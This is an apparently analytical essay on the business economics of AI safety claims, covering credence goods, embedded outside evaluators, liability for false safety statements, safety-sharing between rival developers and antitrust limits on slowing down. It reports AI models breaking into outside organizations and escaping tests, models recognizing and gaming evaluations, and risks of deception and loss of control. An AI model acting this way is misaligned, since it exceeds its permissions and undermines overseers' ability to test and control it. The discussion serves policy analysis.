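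The caution seems to have helped. The researchers estimated that the recall raised competitors' sales by 35.3% on average, and that each extra 10,000 yuan of advertising reduced this gain by 23.1%. Ads about quality accounted for the entire reduction.

Switching alone is unlikely to explain the sales figure. To raise the combined sales of 62 models by 35.3%, the Sagitar would have had to lose about 22 times as many sales as the average competitor made. The gains may have been concentrated in models that sold very few cars, which would make the average percentage misleading. Chinese car sales also tend to rise toward the end of the year, which could have inflated the estimate if the method didn't fully adjust for that rise. The finding about advertising is more believable, because the same pattern appeared after another recall. But the advertising cuts reflect managers' fears about how customers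 would react, and those fears may have been mistaken.

*Mitigating negative spillover effects in a product-harm crisis* (Zhang and Lim, 2021) reports two experiments that tested competitors' messages. Participants read that a food brand had recalled a product because of an illness, and saw market shares that made a competing brand either the market leader or a challenger. The competitor then stressed its own strengths, contrasted itself with the brand in trouble, or did not respond. In one version, a challenger drew the contrast in a Facebook post.

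A leader and a challenger benefited about equally from stressing their own strengths. People who thought well of the message also thought better of the brand and were more willing to buy from it. Drawing a contrast with a rival worked better for a challenger than for a leader. The participants only said what they would buy, shortly after reading about the illness, so the effects might be smaller in a real shop a month later.

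Cleeren, van Heerde and Dekimpe (2012), in *Rising From the Ashes*, suggested why a contrast can backfire. Customers consider a company's motives, and extra advertising right after a competitor's failure can look like an attempt to exploit it. They expected this to be worse when the failed company had admitted blame. But they argued that an admission may also help competitors, because customers then know who was at fault.

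The experiments seem to conflict with the Chinese data, in which talking about quality reduced competitors' gains. One explanation is that everyone in the experiments had just read about the illness, so they were already thinking about it and a reassuring message could only help. Many car buyers in China had probably paid little attention to the recall, and an ad about quality might have prompted them to compare brands. If this is right, a competitor should reassure people who are already asking questions and avoid raising the subject with others.

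Anthropic's report on its own break-ins, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, drew this kind of contrast by listing four ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Zhang and Lim's results suggest that such a contrast suits Anthropic better among consumers, where it is a challenger, than among businesses, where Ramp's data put it slightly ahead of OpenAI. But the experiments involved a competitor whose food was fine, while Anthropic's models had done much the same thing as OpenAI's. That left Anthropic closer to GM's position with the pedals. It is safest to check for the fault before talking about being different, and Anthropic did at least check first.

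### One message, three audiences

Business buyers are the easiest audience for a message about safety. They have specific questions about errors and security, which a developer can answer in a meeting without alarming anyone else. Gioino thinks that engineers and corporate buyers take Anthropic's warnings as a sign of diligence, though she adds that these people would probably have trusted the company anyway. Tone matters even with business buyers. The Wisconsin School of Business interviewed two marketing specialists about the Super Bowl commercials. Arora thought the commercials were effective positioning for a challenger, while Seitz wondered whether a "mean-spirited" attack would help a company that wants to look responsible to corporate clients.

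The general public has less reason to study the details and is more likely to remember the pictures. For this audience, the February commercials were probably a better model than the July one, because they showed viewers one simple difference between Claude and ChatGPT. A safety message could do the same if it described something a user can see, such as how a chatbot responds to a child in distress.

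Investors care about growth, so a warning about AI can be bad news for them even when it wins Anthropic customers. In the example with firms A and B, A's shareholders come out slightly ahead. An investor who also owns shares in B, and in the companies that build data centers for both, is worse off because the two firms together have lost 3.5 customers. Baker asked Amodei to be a better advocate for his *industry*, as one would expect from someone who invests across it. Anthropic's future shareholders also had some reason to worry. Constantin wrote that the expected price of $2 trillion depended almost entirely on what AI will do in the future. Public opposition to the technology could limit that.

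A developer can tailor its message to each audience, but it can't stop one audience from seeing what was meant for another. Purchasing managers watch the World Cup, and newspapers report on filings meant for investors. On July 30, three weeks after introducing its campaign, Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three organizations. A bank's security team could read the full report and decide how much the differences from OpenAI's case mattered, but most people who had seen the commercial probably saw only a headline suggesting that AI can't be trusted.

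## Can a safety claim be checked, and what does breaking it cost?

Someone who saw only that headline couldn't tell whether Anthropic had been careless or unlucky. Anyone who buys what economists call a credence good has this problem. Darby and Karni, who introduced the term in 1973, used repairs as an example. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs, the driver still doesn't know whether the old part would have lasted ten more years.

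Some kinds of AI safety are easier to judge than others. A bank can count how often a model invents figures and will know within weeks whether there is a problem. But safeguards against bioweapons, or against a model escaping its developer's control, are a credence good, meaning that buyers can't easily judge their quality even after using them, because in most years nothing happens whether the safeguards are good or bad.

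Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. A buyer starts out thinking that a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, then sees it go three years without an accident. A careful developer would manage that 97% of the time and a careless one 86%, so the buyer should now be 53% sure that this one is careful. Reaching 90% would take more than fifty years without an accident. Anthropic has existed for five years, and its models have changed so much in that time that its early record is weak evidence about the current ones.

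### How careful sellers lose out

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed how this ignorance can damage a market. His example was used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") and the buyer doesn't.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a year's subscription does $110 worth of work, and an accident would cost the customer $1,000. With the accident rates above, the careful developer's product is worth $100 and the careless one's $60. The careful product costs $85 to supply and the careless one $50. If buyers could tell them apart, both developers could make a profit. If they can't, and half the products are careful, they will pay at most $80, the average value. The careful developer then loses $5 on every sale. It has to leave the market or stop being careful, after which buyers will pay at most $60. Buyers would have paid $95 for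 the careful product, but no developer can sell it at a profit because buyers can't tell which product it is.

One solution is for each developer to guarantee that it will cover its customers' losses from accidents. Both products are then worth $110 to a buyer. The guarantee costs the careful developer $10 per customer on average and the careless one $50, which brings their total costs to $95 and $100. The careful developer can charge $99, and the careless one can't match that without losing money. But the developers' existing indemnities are for copyright claims, and a company can't credibly promise to pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. A guarantee to customers also doesn't cover harm to anyone else.

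Anthropic's growth shows that a developer with a reputation for care can do well in this market. Customers can judge how well a model writes code, so a developer with an excellent model can pay for precautions that no customer rewards. Akerlof's argument still suggests that those precautions are vulnerable, because profits from capability fund them and the developer has a reason to cut them if a competitor catches up.

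Customers can also reward the wrong precautions. Suppose a developer can spend $1 million either on monitoring that cuts its annual chance of an accident from 5% to 3%, or on a certificate that cuts it to 4.9%. If customers see only the certificate, it may be more profitable. Checking whether a test computer was really offline would have prevented Anthropic's break-ins in 2026, but it wouldn't have impressed customers.

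Insurers could in principle check safety claims for customers, since they lose money if they misjudge the risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites cases in which insurers audited their clients and enforced safety codes. But critics have found insurers encouraging "box-checking exercises" that protect a client from liability without making anyone safer. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks a carefully designed insurance mandate would be needed to get the benefits of insurer oversight for AI developers.

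### What can outsiders check?

Most published evidence about a model's safety comes from the company selling it. The developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes the report. Outside testers have often examined models before release, but the developer has controlled much of what the public hears. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had given early versions of o3 to government institutes and private testers, and that it reported their findings "where possible and relevant".

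Even honest test results can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities may go undetected. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" safety is premature. Companies rarely make precise, standardized claims that someone could prove wrong, and it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at the tests.

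Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing only the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an outsider can't learn by testing the model.

Independent ratings rely heavily on what developers disclose. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI developers' openness, gives OpenAI 0 for explaining how it acquired its training data. OpenAI had named some broad sources, such as public web pages and data from partners, but evidently not in enough detail. A score like this measures openness, so a buyer can't tell from it whether a developer's safeguards work. A developer with weak safeguards could raise its score by publishing more about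 them.

An evaluator who works inside the company can see much more. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

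These evaluators may publish, but the developers keep some control over the evidence:

| Evaluator and host | What it may publish | What the host may keep out |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its own risk assessments | Non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports, including unfavorable findings | Confidential information, and what employees say if OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo can't establish it independently |
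| Transluce at OpenAI | A report on released models | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. All three evaluators in the table are allowed to tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions, which helps readers judge how much to discount a report.

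OpenAI's evaluators have less access than Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

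Goodfire, by contrast, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work. He still welcomed the program because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it.

### Who pays the evaluators?

METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

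An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, provides good evidence for that view. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported that dirty plants were within the limits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid from a central pool and whose readings another team might recheck. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things together, so the result doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. Measuring soot is also much easier than measuring whether a model might deceive its developer.

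Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to be a real check, and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The point about authority is more serious, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

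Outside evaluators have found faults that developers had missed. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI, involving someone from Redwood Research, also revealed new weaknesses.

### What METR said about Anthropic's August report

Anthropic publishes risk reports on the dangers of its own models, and METR checked two sections of the August 2026 edition. One concerned the risk that AI would speed up AI research so much that people lose control of it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

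METR had also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its best estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but omitted how close to two it was and how uncertain.

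Customers could not have discovered this without METR, and they can't check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to supply the missing material. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The reason for secrecy is plausible, since publishing a faster way to build AI could undermine the caution that METR is there to encourage. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage. The buyer of a credence good now has to trust METR as well as Anthropic. This is still an improvement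 because METR doesn't sell Claude and has publicly disagreed with Anthropic.

### Does a safety brand soften the blow of a failure?

A good reputation could earn a developer the benefit of the doubt after an accident, or it could make customers feel more betrayed. Which happens may depend on whether the failure looks like bad luck or a broken promise.

Suppose customers are 90% sure that a safety-branded developer is careful and 50% sure that an ordinary one is. With the same 1% and 5% accident chances as before, an accident should lower their confidence to 64% in the safety-branded developer and 17% in the ordinary one. The brand reduces the loss of confidence from 33 points to 26.

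Now suppose a newspaper reveals that the developer secretly skipped safety tests it had promised to run. Say a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of doing this in a given year, and a careless one has a 5% chance. Confidence that the developer is careful then falls by 75 points, to 15%, for the safety-branded developer and by 48 points, to 2%, for the ordinary one. Customers have much less reason to forgive a lie than an accident, because careful companies do sometimes have accidents.

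Real customers may be less forgiving than this. Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, studied car recalls in the United States from 1975 to 1999 and found that makers with a high reputation lost more market share after a recall than makers with a poor one. They argue that buyers expect more from a respected brand, so a defect violates their expectations more. Someone who paid extra for reliability has more reason to be upset by a recall than someone who bought a cheap car knowing it might break down. The press may also cover a respected maker's recall more heavily, which would add to the loss even if buyers reacted the same way to news of any maker's recall.

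Other research has found that a good reputation protects a company. In *Impact of Product-Harm Crises on Brand Equity*, Dawar and Pillutla (2000) found through a survey and two experiments that people interpret a company's response to a crisis based on what they already expected of the company. Those who think well of it are more likely to give it credit for an ambiguous response.

Janney and Gove (2011) offer a way to reconcile these findings. They studied a scandal in which many US companies had secretly backdated their managers' stock options to make them more valuable. A good general reputation for social responsibility partly protected a company's share price when its backdating came to light. But companies with a reputation for good governance suffered larger falls, presumably because investors saw them as hypocrites. On this evidence, Anthropic's reputation for safety would help it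 in a billing scandal but hurt it if one of its models caused a disaster.

The 2026 test escapes weakened both Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims to be careful, but too few customers left either company to show which brand suffered more. A failure that harmed customers after the developer had specifically promised to prevent it would be a better test.

A failure at a developer that markets itself on safety could also hurt its rivals more than a failure at another developer would, because customers may conclude that if the company with the best reputation was careless, no developer is careful.

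### When is a safety claim illegal?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that mislead their customers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, though an inquiry isn't a finding that anyone broke the law.

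To show deception, the FTC needs a statement or omission that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decision. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A developer that advertises its safety therefore gives the agency more statements to examine. The FTC can still act against a competitor that says less about safety if its practices are unfair, meaning they cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid.

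Volkswagen's case shows how expensive a false claim can be. The FTC sued the company in 2016 for advertising its cars as "clean diesel", and the settlement that year set aside up to $10 billion for their owners. Buyers had paid more than their cars were worth, so their loss was easy to see. A ChatGPT or Claude subscriber's loss would be harder to identify if the developer had exaggerated its precautions against bioweapons and no attack had happened.

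California's Senate Bill 53 covers that situation more directly. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

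Investors could claim far more. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an IPO can sue over a false or misleading statement about something important in the registration statement, without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Investors misled elsewhere, such as in a press release, generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

Listing a danger as a risk doesn't always protect a company from investor lawsuits. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet over risk disclosures that described security failures as only a possibility when Google had already discovered one. Anthropic's S-1 does disclose that its models got into other organizations' systems, so a similar claim over those incidents should be harder to win.

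Regulators have also used securities law against false reassurance about safety. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing told the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. The Securities and Exchange Commission said Boeing already knew that a flight-control system posed a safety problem. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the charge that it had misled investors, without admitting or denying it.

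A developer is much more likely to be punished under these laws for a specific claim than for a vague one. Courts usually dismiss a phrase like "safety is our highest priority" as puffery, praise too general for anyone to rely on. Promising to run a particular test before every release is much riskier, because others can check whether the developer did. Cautious lawyers may therefore steer developers toward vague claims, which are the least useful to customers. But the same risk makes a specific promise more believable, since a careless developer has more to fear from making it.

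## When does it pay to make a rival safer?

A developer can win customers by keeping a specific safety promise only while its rivals can't make the same one. If they copy the safeguard behind that promise, the whole industry becomes safer, but the developer loses its selling point.

Suppose a new safeguard has won firm A 2 customers from firm B. If B copies it, those 2 may well go back. A would also face less risk of spillover from an accident at B, but the benefit is small. In the earlier example, such an accident leaves A with 2 fewer customers, so making it ten percentage points less likely saves A only 0.2 customers on average. A should therefore keep the safeguard to itself, unless it also helps prevent a catastrophe in which A would lose all 30 of its customers. In that case, A gains from letting B copy it if this makes the catastrophe at least seven percentage points less likely.

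But many safeguards don't win customers. A filter that blocks questions about bioweapons attracts hardly anyone to A, so A loses few customers when B installs the same filter. If the filter is expensive or annoys users, A even has a commercial reason to want B to copy it, because B could otherwise offer a cheaper or more convenient product. Developers should therefore be most willing to share the safeguards that attract the fewest customers.

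### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants competitors to copy the company, including the practices that help it compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained how this "race to the top" is supposed to work. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that other developers can use them. It also adopts some responsible practice, X, which attracts recruits who care about it. Amodei asks those who join to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few recruits have done this, he wrote, the other companies "become much more interested in X". He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

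Each practice attracts extra recruits to Anthropic only until its rivals copy it, but until they do, it makes only Anthropic's own models safer. Asking recruits to tell others about the practice shortens Anthropic's head start, which is some evidence that Amodei means what he says. However, his evidence that the approach works is his own experience, and he gave no figures.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, also thought that a reputation for safety probably helps a company attract talent and customers. But they warned that safety research can make models more capable, so a company that publishes it may help its competitors. They found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about better ways to train models with human feedback, which makes a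 chatbot more useful as well as safer. So some of the research the companies gave away had commercial value. But the companies may have kept their best results on human feedback unpublished, and a count of papers would miss those.

In its February 2026 assessment of the race to the top, Anthropic (2026) counted the spread of safety frameworks as a success. Anthropic had introduced its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Some companies also added bioweapons filters like Anthropic's. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic. Laws in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks.

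Anthropic was less satisfied with the results once models became more dangerous. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold in its framework would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Rivals are unlikely to copy an expensive safeguard when the developer recommending it isn't sure it's needed yet.

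### Did rivals copy Anthropic or respond to the same pressure?

In *Two Anthropics*, a blog post on the company's strategy, Dubach (2026) objected that developers under similar regulatory pressure might have written similar frameworks without Anthropic. Laws can't explain the early frameworks, because California's, for example, passed only in 2025. But governments were applying pressure before then. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading developers in July 2023, and Britain asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, days before a summit in Seoul where 16 companies promised to produce one. METR was also promoting the idea in 2023, so some of the resemblance may come from shared advice.

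Practices that governments hadn't asked for would be a better test. Amodei's promise to let in outside evaluators is a fairly good example because Sam Altman soon matched it, although both companies had just disclosed break-ins by their models and needed to reassure people. OpenAI also copied the evaluators' presence, which outsiders could easily see, more fully than their access. Anthropic probably made these practices spread faster, but it's hard to say how much less the other companies would have done without it.

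Dubach also argued that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor. Amodei believes the opposite, that a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards. Amodei's view seems more plausible for practices that recruits or customers can see, because companies usually imitate a competitor that is beating them. Dubach's seems more plausible for burdensome precautions that nobody rewards. If Anthropic delays a release to test a model more thoroughly, for example, a rival can gain more by releasing its own model first than by copying the delay. Amodei also acknowledges that Anthropic's efforts to stay in the lead speed up the whole field.

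### Does a leader want rules that hurt its rivals?

Anthropic also wants laws that would force its rivals to be safer, and critics suspect a commercial motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused the company of using fear to capture regulators. The economic reasoning behind the suspicion is sound. A rule that cost every developer $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, but 10% for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million. A rule that requires something Anthropic already does would cost it even less.

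Anthropic replies that it wants to spare small companies. California's Senate Bill 53, which it supported, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic also asked that any future regulator try to protect smaller developers from unnecessary burdens. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush startups, but it doesn't cover rivals of Anthropic's own size, such as OpenAI and Google, which would have to comply.

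A selfish motive wouldn't make the rule a bad one, since a law that costs a careless rival money may also make it more careful. The rule's details matter more. Amodei has proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI that improves itself and a slower pace for the frontier generally. A law that stopped every developer at the same level of capability would let the others catch up with the leader, while one that limited how fast each developer could improve would preserve the lead. Anthropic's rivals therefore have good reason to ask which version it wants.

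### What have developers done for one another?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the companies wanted to find problems their own tests might have missed, such as made-up facts and unintended behavior. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies then published their results.

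The tests covered only models that were already public, so neither company had to reveal what it was about to release. Either could still have lost some advantage by taking part. Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than its own models, which was awkward to publish for a developer that markets itself on safety. It also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse, and OpenAI could use that finding to fix them. But customers would have had to read a technical report to learn any of this, and there is no sign that many switched because of it.

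Anthropic separated safety from the rest of its business. Shortly before the results came out, it cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. But it said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests and benchmarks.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives developers a more regular way to share information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to tell each other about flaws in their safeguards, threats from attackers and dangerous new capabilities. A developer should lose little by sharing a flaw in its safeguards, because attackers who know about the flaw can use it whether or not competitors know about it too. The members share this information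 privately, so outsiders can't tell how much they pass on or hold back.

An agreement to share warnings depends on each member's own monitoring, because a company can't warn its competitors about a danger it hasn't recognized. In the break-ins of summer 2026, OpenAI's leaders took weeks to understand what their agents were doing.

### Project Glasswing and the cryptography statement

Anthropic gave a more valuable gift through Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reports that Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the project and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

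Anthropic let its partners use the model for defensive work but did not give them the model itself. It also withheld access from the general public, independent security researchers, and companies in China and Russia. OpenAI and xAI were not among the named partners. So Anthropic was helping Google and Microsoft secure their browsers, operating systems and cloud services, which is different from making their AI models safer.

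Mosk compared the partners with Chinese technology companies, which had no access. Relative to these companies, the partners more than doubled the number of security flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 a month for each partner. They took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers used within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

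The last figure overstates the improvement. If attackers use 14 of 1,000 known flaws, the share is 1.4%. If defenders then find another 1,800 that nobody uses, the share falls to 0.5%, even though attackers still use 14. Mosk found no change in the number of flaws that attackers used. That is still reassuring, because the extra disclosures could have given attackers ideas and apparently didn't. The comparison with Chinese companies is also imperfect, because they follow different disclosure rules and because Anthropic chose its partners for their importance rather than at random.

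Companies outside the project may have benefited too. Independent researchers who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. The partners were now finding their own flaws, so the researchers moved on to code that Mythos hadn't searched.

The gift probably cost Anthropic some sales, since it could have charged more companies for Mythos sooner. But Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, so a security flaw in their systems can expose its own. The project also showed large potential customers how good Mythos was. If a rival is also a supplier or a customer, helping it may be profitable even when the two-firm model implies otherwise, because that model covers only competition for customers.

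The most recent example of cooperation is a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government and consulted it on what to make public. They announced that the weaknesses exist but pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. It is unclear how much of the mathematics they showed each other.

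Neither company gave up much by cooperating. Each had its own discovery, so neither could have claimed to be the only one with such a capable model. A company that made the announcement alone might also have looked like the only one building a dangerous model. Both promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on common cryptography. Such safeguards will sometimes get in the way of honest researchers, so each company risks less by imposing them if the other does too.

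### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some safety frameworks let a developer do less if its rivals do less. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that one developer's security measures are worth much less to society if others don't adopt them.

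Anthropic's earlier safety policy required it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026 it divided the policy into measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do and more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. It explained that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

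The policy does include three promises that depend on competitors:

| If Anthropic has strong or clear evidence that ... | It promises to ... |
|---|---|
| it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| all competitors with such models can make that argument | match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed to do so |
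| a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises give competitors some influence over Anthropic. If all of them could prove that their most capable models were safe, Anthropic would have to do the same. If one of them caught up with Anthropic but couldn't prove that its most capable models were safe, Anthropic's promise to wait would no longer apply. Anthropic's (2026) online list of later changes, which runs to version 3.3 in May, shows no changes to these promises.

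Anthropic has a serious reason for the change. A pause by one developer might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe at another, and it would leave the careful developer with less money and influence. But each company judges for itself how careful its rivals are, and safeguards are hard to judge from outside. If company A wrongly believes that company B has dropped a safeguard, A may drop its own, which gives B a real reason to do the same. GovAI preferred an honest policy to promises that Anthropic wouldn't keep, but feared that other developers would use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

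Anthropic said it might still pause in situations its promises don't cover, and it has since delayed a release on its own. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on November 30 that the company wanted time to develop protections against unauthorized hacking by the model. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Six weeks is short, though, and investors might react differently to a longer delay that let OpenAI take Anthropic's customers.

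### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

If no developer wants to slow down alone, they could all agree to slow down together, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI progress. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favorably that day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California.

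In Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report, the subscribers argue that the exchange amounted to an illegal agreement among the main competitors, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that private agreements between self-serving companies are a dangerous way to control AI.

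Amodei and Altman had already disagreed in public about the legal risk. Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. The subscribers could cite Amodei's request as evidence that he knew of a legal problem. His lawyers could answer that he presumably hadn't made a deal yet if he was still asking for permission to hold talks.

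The subscribers have to show that there was an agreement, because the law allows competitors to reach the same decision independently. Four executives can praise the same idea on the same day without having promised each other anything. If there was an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court didn't accept that competition itself was the danger.

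Such agreements warrant suspicion because rivals who meet to discuss safety can also agree not to improve it, which would end the race to the top. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest US car makers of agreeing not to compete on equipment that reduced smog, so that none of them would have to install it before the others, and the companies settled the case.

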